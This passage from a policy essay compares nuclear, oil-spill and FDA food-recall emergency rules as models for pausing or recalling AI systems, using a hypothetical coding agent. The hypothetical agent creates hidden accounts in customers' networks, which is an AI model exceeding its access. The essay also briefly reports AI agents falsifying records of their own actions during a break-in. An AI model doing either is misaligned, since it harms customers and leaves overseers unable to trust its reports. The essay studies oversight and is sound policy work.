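| Friday 30 March | The FDA offers Triangle a voluntary recall and warns that it could order the company to stop distribution within 24 hours |
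| Saturday 31 March | The FDA orders Triangle to stop distribution and offers a hearing, which the company does not request |
| Monday 2 April, 2.30 pm | The FDA orders a recall |
| Friday 20 April | A public-health website posts an FDA notice telling state regulators that Triangle has agreed to comply but has not started the recall |

The FDA's *Amended Order* (2018) gave Triangle 24 hours to notify its buyers and issue a press release, and required weekly progress reports. But the agency depended on the company to carry out the recall and didn't have a full list of its products or customers. CIFOR's *Important FDA Information* (2018) reproduces a notice in which the FDA advised states to use their own powers against shops that refused to remove the products.

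The possibility of a recall order may be more useful than the order. Kaur and Ellison (2018), in *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, noted that the FDA had started the process twice before, both times in 2013. Both companies recalled their products after receiving the formal offer, and Triangle was the first to refuse.

The FDA needed only a reasonable probability of serious harm to act against Triangle's kratom, not proof that it had made anyone ill. The agency said in its announcement that the salmonella strains in the products had no known link to an outbreak it was investigating. By contrast, H.R. 9917, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, requires an incident to have occurred.

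After the hearing, the FDA must cancel or change its order if the evidence isn't good enough. Otherwise, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018), it generally ends the recall through its ordinary procedure, which requires reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. The company pays for the recall and may also owe fees and fines if it disobeys. The recall law does not offer compensation for a false alarm.

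| | Nuclear plant | Oil spill | Food recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Operator | Company responsible, under a federal coordinator | Company, after an offer from the FDA |
| What shifts authority | Danger to the public, for decisions outside the plant; an NRC order, for the reactor | A substantial threat to public health or welfare | Refusal or a missed deadline |
| If the company does nothing | Automatic systems can shut down the reactor | The government must respond to a substantial threat | Sales continue until the FDA or a state intervenes |
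| Who pays | Operator, its insurers and an industry pool | Company, with a federal fund as backup | Company |
| Who permits a restart | Operator, or the NRC after a safety limit is exceeded | Coordinator ends the clean-up; drilling needs separate permits | FDA cancels the order or ends the recall |

### One AI incident under all three rules

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that runs on the developer's servers. At 9 am on a Tuesday, the developer's monitoring software detects that the agent has started creating hidden accounts in customers' networks. The agent enters 20 more networks every hour. The engineers think they can fix the fault by 9 am on Thursday, and the company wants to keep the service running until then.

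To compare the rules fairly, assume that in each case the company tells officials at 9.30 am, officials need an hour to choose their first step, and the company obeys orders immediately. Assume also that the food regulator gives the company 24 hours to accept a voluntary pause, about as long as Triangle had.

| Time | Nuclear rule | Oil-spill rule | Food rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9.00 am | The alert passes a written emergency level | The company starts work on a repair | The company starts work on a repair |
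| 9.15 am | The company must have declared an emergency | Repair continues | Repair continues |
| 9.30 am | The company notifies the authorities | The company notifies the coordinator | The company notifies the regulator |
| 10.30 am | Officials tell customers to disconnect the agent | The coordinator orders a pause, with 30 networks affected | The regulator offers a voluntary pause |
| Wednesday, 10.30 am | The agent is still running | The agent is offline | The regulator orders a pause, with 510 networks affected |
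| Thursday, 9.00 am | The repair is ready, with up to 960 networks affected | The coordinator reviews the repair | The company can use its hearing, due by Friday morning, to argue for a restart |

The oil-spill rule looks best because the official in charge can order a pause without waiting for the company to refuse. This helps only if the official can judge the danger within an hour. The officials in Houston could not have done so in April 2010, and an AI coordinator with an equally small staff might let the company keep running the model.

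Small changes to the other rules could halt the agent much sooner. The food law sets no minimum time for the company to respond, so a regulator could allow one hour instead of 24. The pause would then come at 11.30 am on Tuesday, with 50 networks affected. If the nuclear rule included an automatic shutdown like those in real reactors, the agent could stop within minutes. A federal regulator with the NRC's powers could also order a shutdown before Thursday.

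The rules rank differently if the alarm was false, perhaps because the accounts belonged to a harmless update that another team had forgotten to announce. The oil-spill rule would have cut off every customer that morning, while the food rule would have given the company a day to explain.

### Where the comparisons fail

The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, so it doesn't depend entirely on the operator to report problems. No government has comparable inspectors inside AI developers. The FDA can buy a suspicious product and test it, but an outsider cannot buy a model that a company uses only internally. Without inspectors or live data, a 15-minute reporting rule would work only if the developer noticed the problem and complied.

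Measurements are also less settled in AI. A reactor's operators and its regulator agree on what a radiation reading measures, and a laboratory can confirm salmonella. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. The Macondo test shows that even a precise measurement can be hard to interpret, but everyone there knew what the figure of 6,600 psi measured. AI agents can also tamper with the evidence. During the Hugging Face break-in, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions.

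In nuclear emergency plans, the main zone for protecting people from a radioactive plume usually extends about ten miles from the plant, so state and local officials know whom they may need to evacuate. A hosted AI model may have users in more than a hundred countries. The nearest equivalent to an evacuation is telling customers to disconnect, which could require officials in many places. A shutdown order from one government could also interrupt services in countries that had no say in it. The food law lets the FDA limit a stop order to certain areas when that is safe, but a geographical limit would not help if the model itself were attacking computers abroad.

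The emergencies also differ in speed. Contaminated food usually reaches people over days or weeks, so a hearing within two days can still come in time. AI agents can copy data or break into a network in minutes. The nuclear deadlines are the closest to that speed, but even they give operators half an hour to notify the authorities.

Food recalls are the best comparison for models that people have downloaded, because other people already have the product and the producer has to ask for it back. The FDA's advice to states after the Triangle order suggests going to distributors and shops when the producer is slow, and AI officials could contact download sites and cloud companies in the same way. But unlike destroyed food, deleted model weights can be replaced from any remaining copy, so a recall could reduce the number of copies without ending the danger.

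### Five choices for an AI law

An AI law could borrow from all three systems, starting with the nuclear rules on who must act when an alert arrives. Those rules give the job to trained staff on duty, who can protect the public without calling an executive. An AI law could require each large developer to have someone on duty at all hours with the authority to pause any model. The company would have to pay several salaries, its executives would lose some control, and a tired or inexperienced employee might cut off millions of users. The first decision would also rest with someone whose employer loses money from a pause.

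The law could then set a deadline after which a government may decide. The food statute's wording is useful because it treats failure to act the same as refusal, which avoids disputes like the one over Fable 5. The nuclear rule starts the clock at a better point, when the warning signs become available. A short deadline would require the government to keep its own experts on call, and they would still know less about the model than its developer. The law would also need a penalty for developers that wait for the deadline to pass, such as losing a liability cap, as happens under oil-spill law.

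Both sides may still be unsure when the deadline arrives. A default to pause would settle the matter, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for some of its own research, but it would also make false alarms more expensive. If a developer had 20 unresolved alarms a year and each pause cost it and its customers $2 million, the default would cost $40 million a year. If only one alarm was real, pausing would have to prevent more than $40 million of harm to be worthwhile. For a model that hospitals rely on, the default could instead be a switch to an older version or a limit on risky functions. Lawmakers should not assume that the most drastic measure is the safest. At Macondo, closing the well stopped the spill but risked causing a worse one.

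Developers and their advisers may also need protection when they stop a model in good faith. During the Macondo response, experts from other oil companies worried about their legal position and may have held back advice. Federal law protects people who help with an oil spill, unless they are grossly negligent, but it does not protect the company responsible. An AI law could go further by excusing a developer from contract penalties for a reasonable emergency pause and preventing courts from treating the pause as an admission of fault. Customers would then bear more of the cost of outages, and a developer might call a commercial decision a safety pause. The law could limit both problems by protecting only short, reported pauses, while keeping the developer liable for the fault that caused the incident.

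The last choice is how a model returns to service. Under the nuclear approach, a developer could restart after a minor pause but would need official consent after a serious failure. For serious cases, the law could copy Allen's short extensions, with new evidence at each review and conditions such as a written plan for stopping again. Short orders would avoid the open-ended shutdowns that H.R. 9917 allows, but they would take up officials' and engineers' time during an emergency, and a dangerous model could return because an official missed a renewal. The law could prevent that by keeping the model offline for a few extra hours when a renewal is late, though this would lengthen the outage for users.
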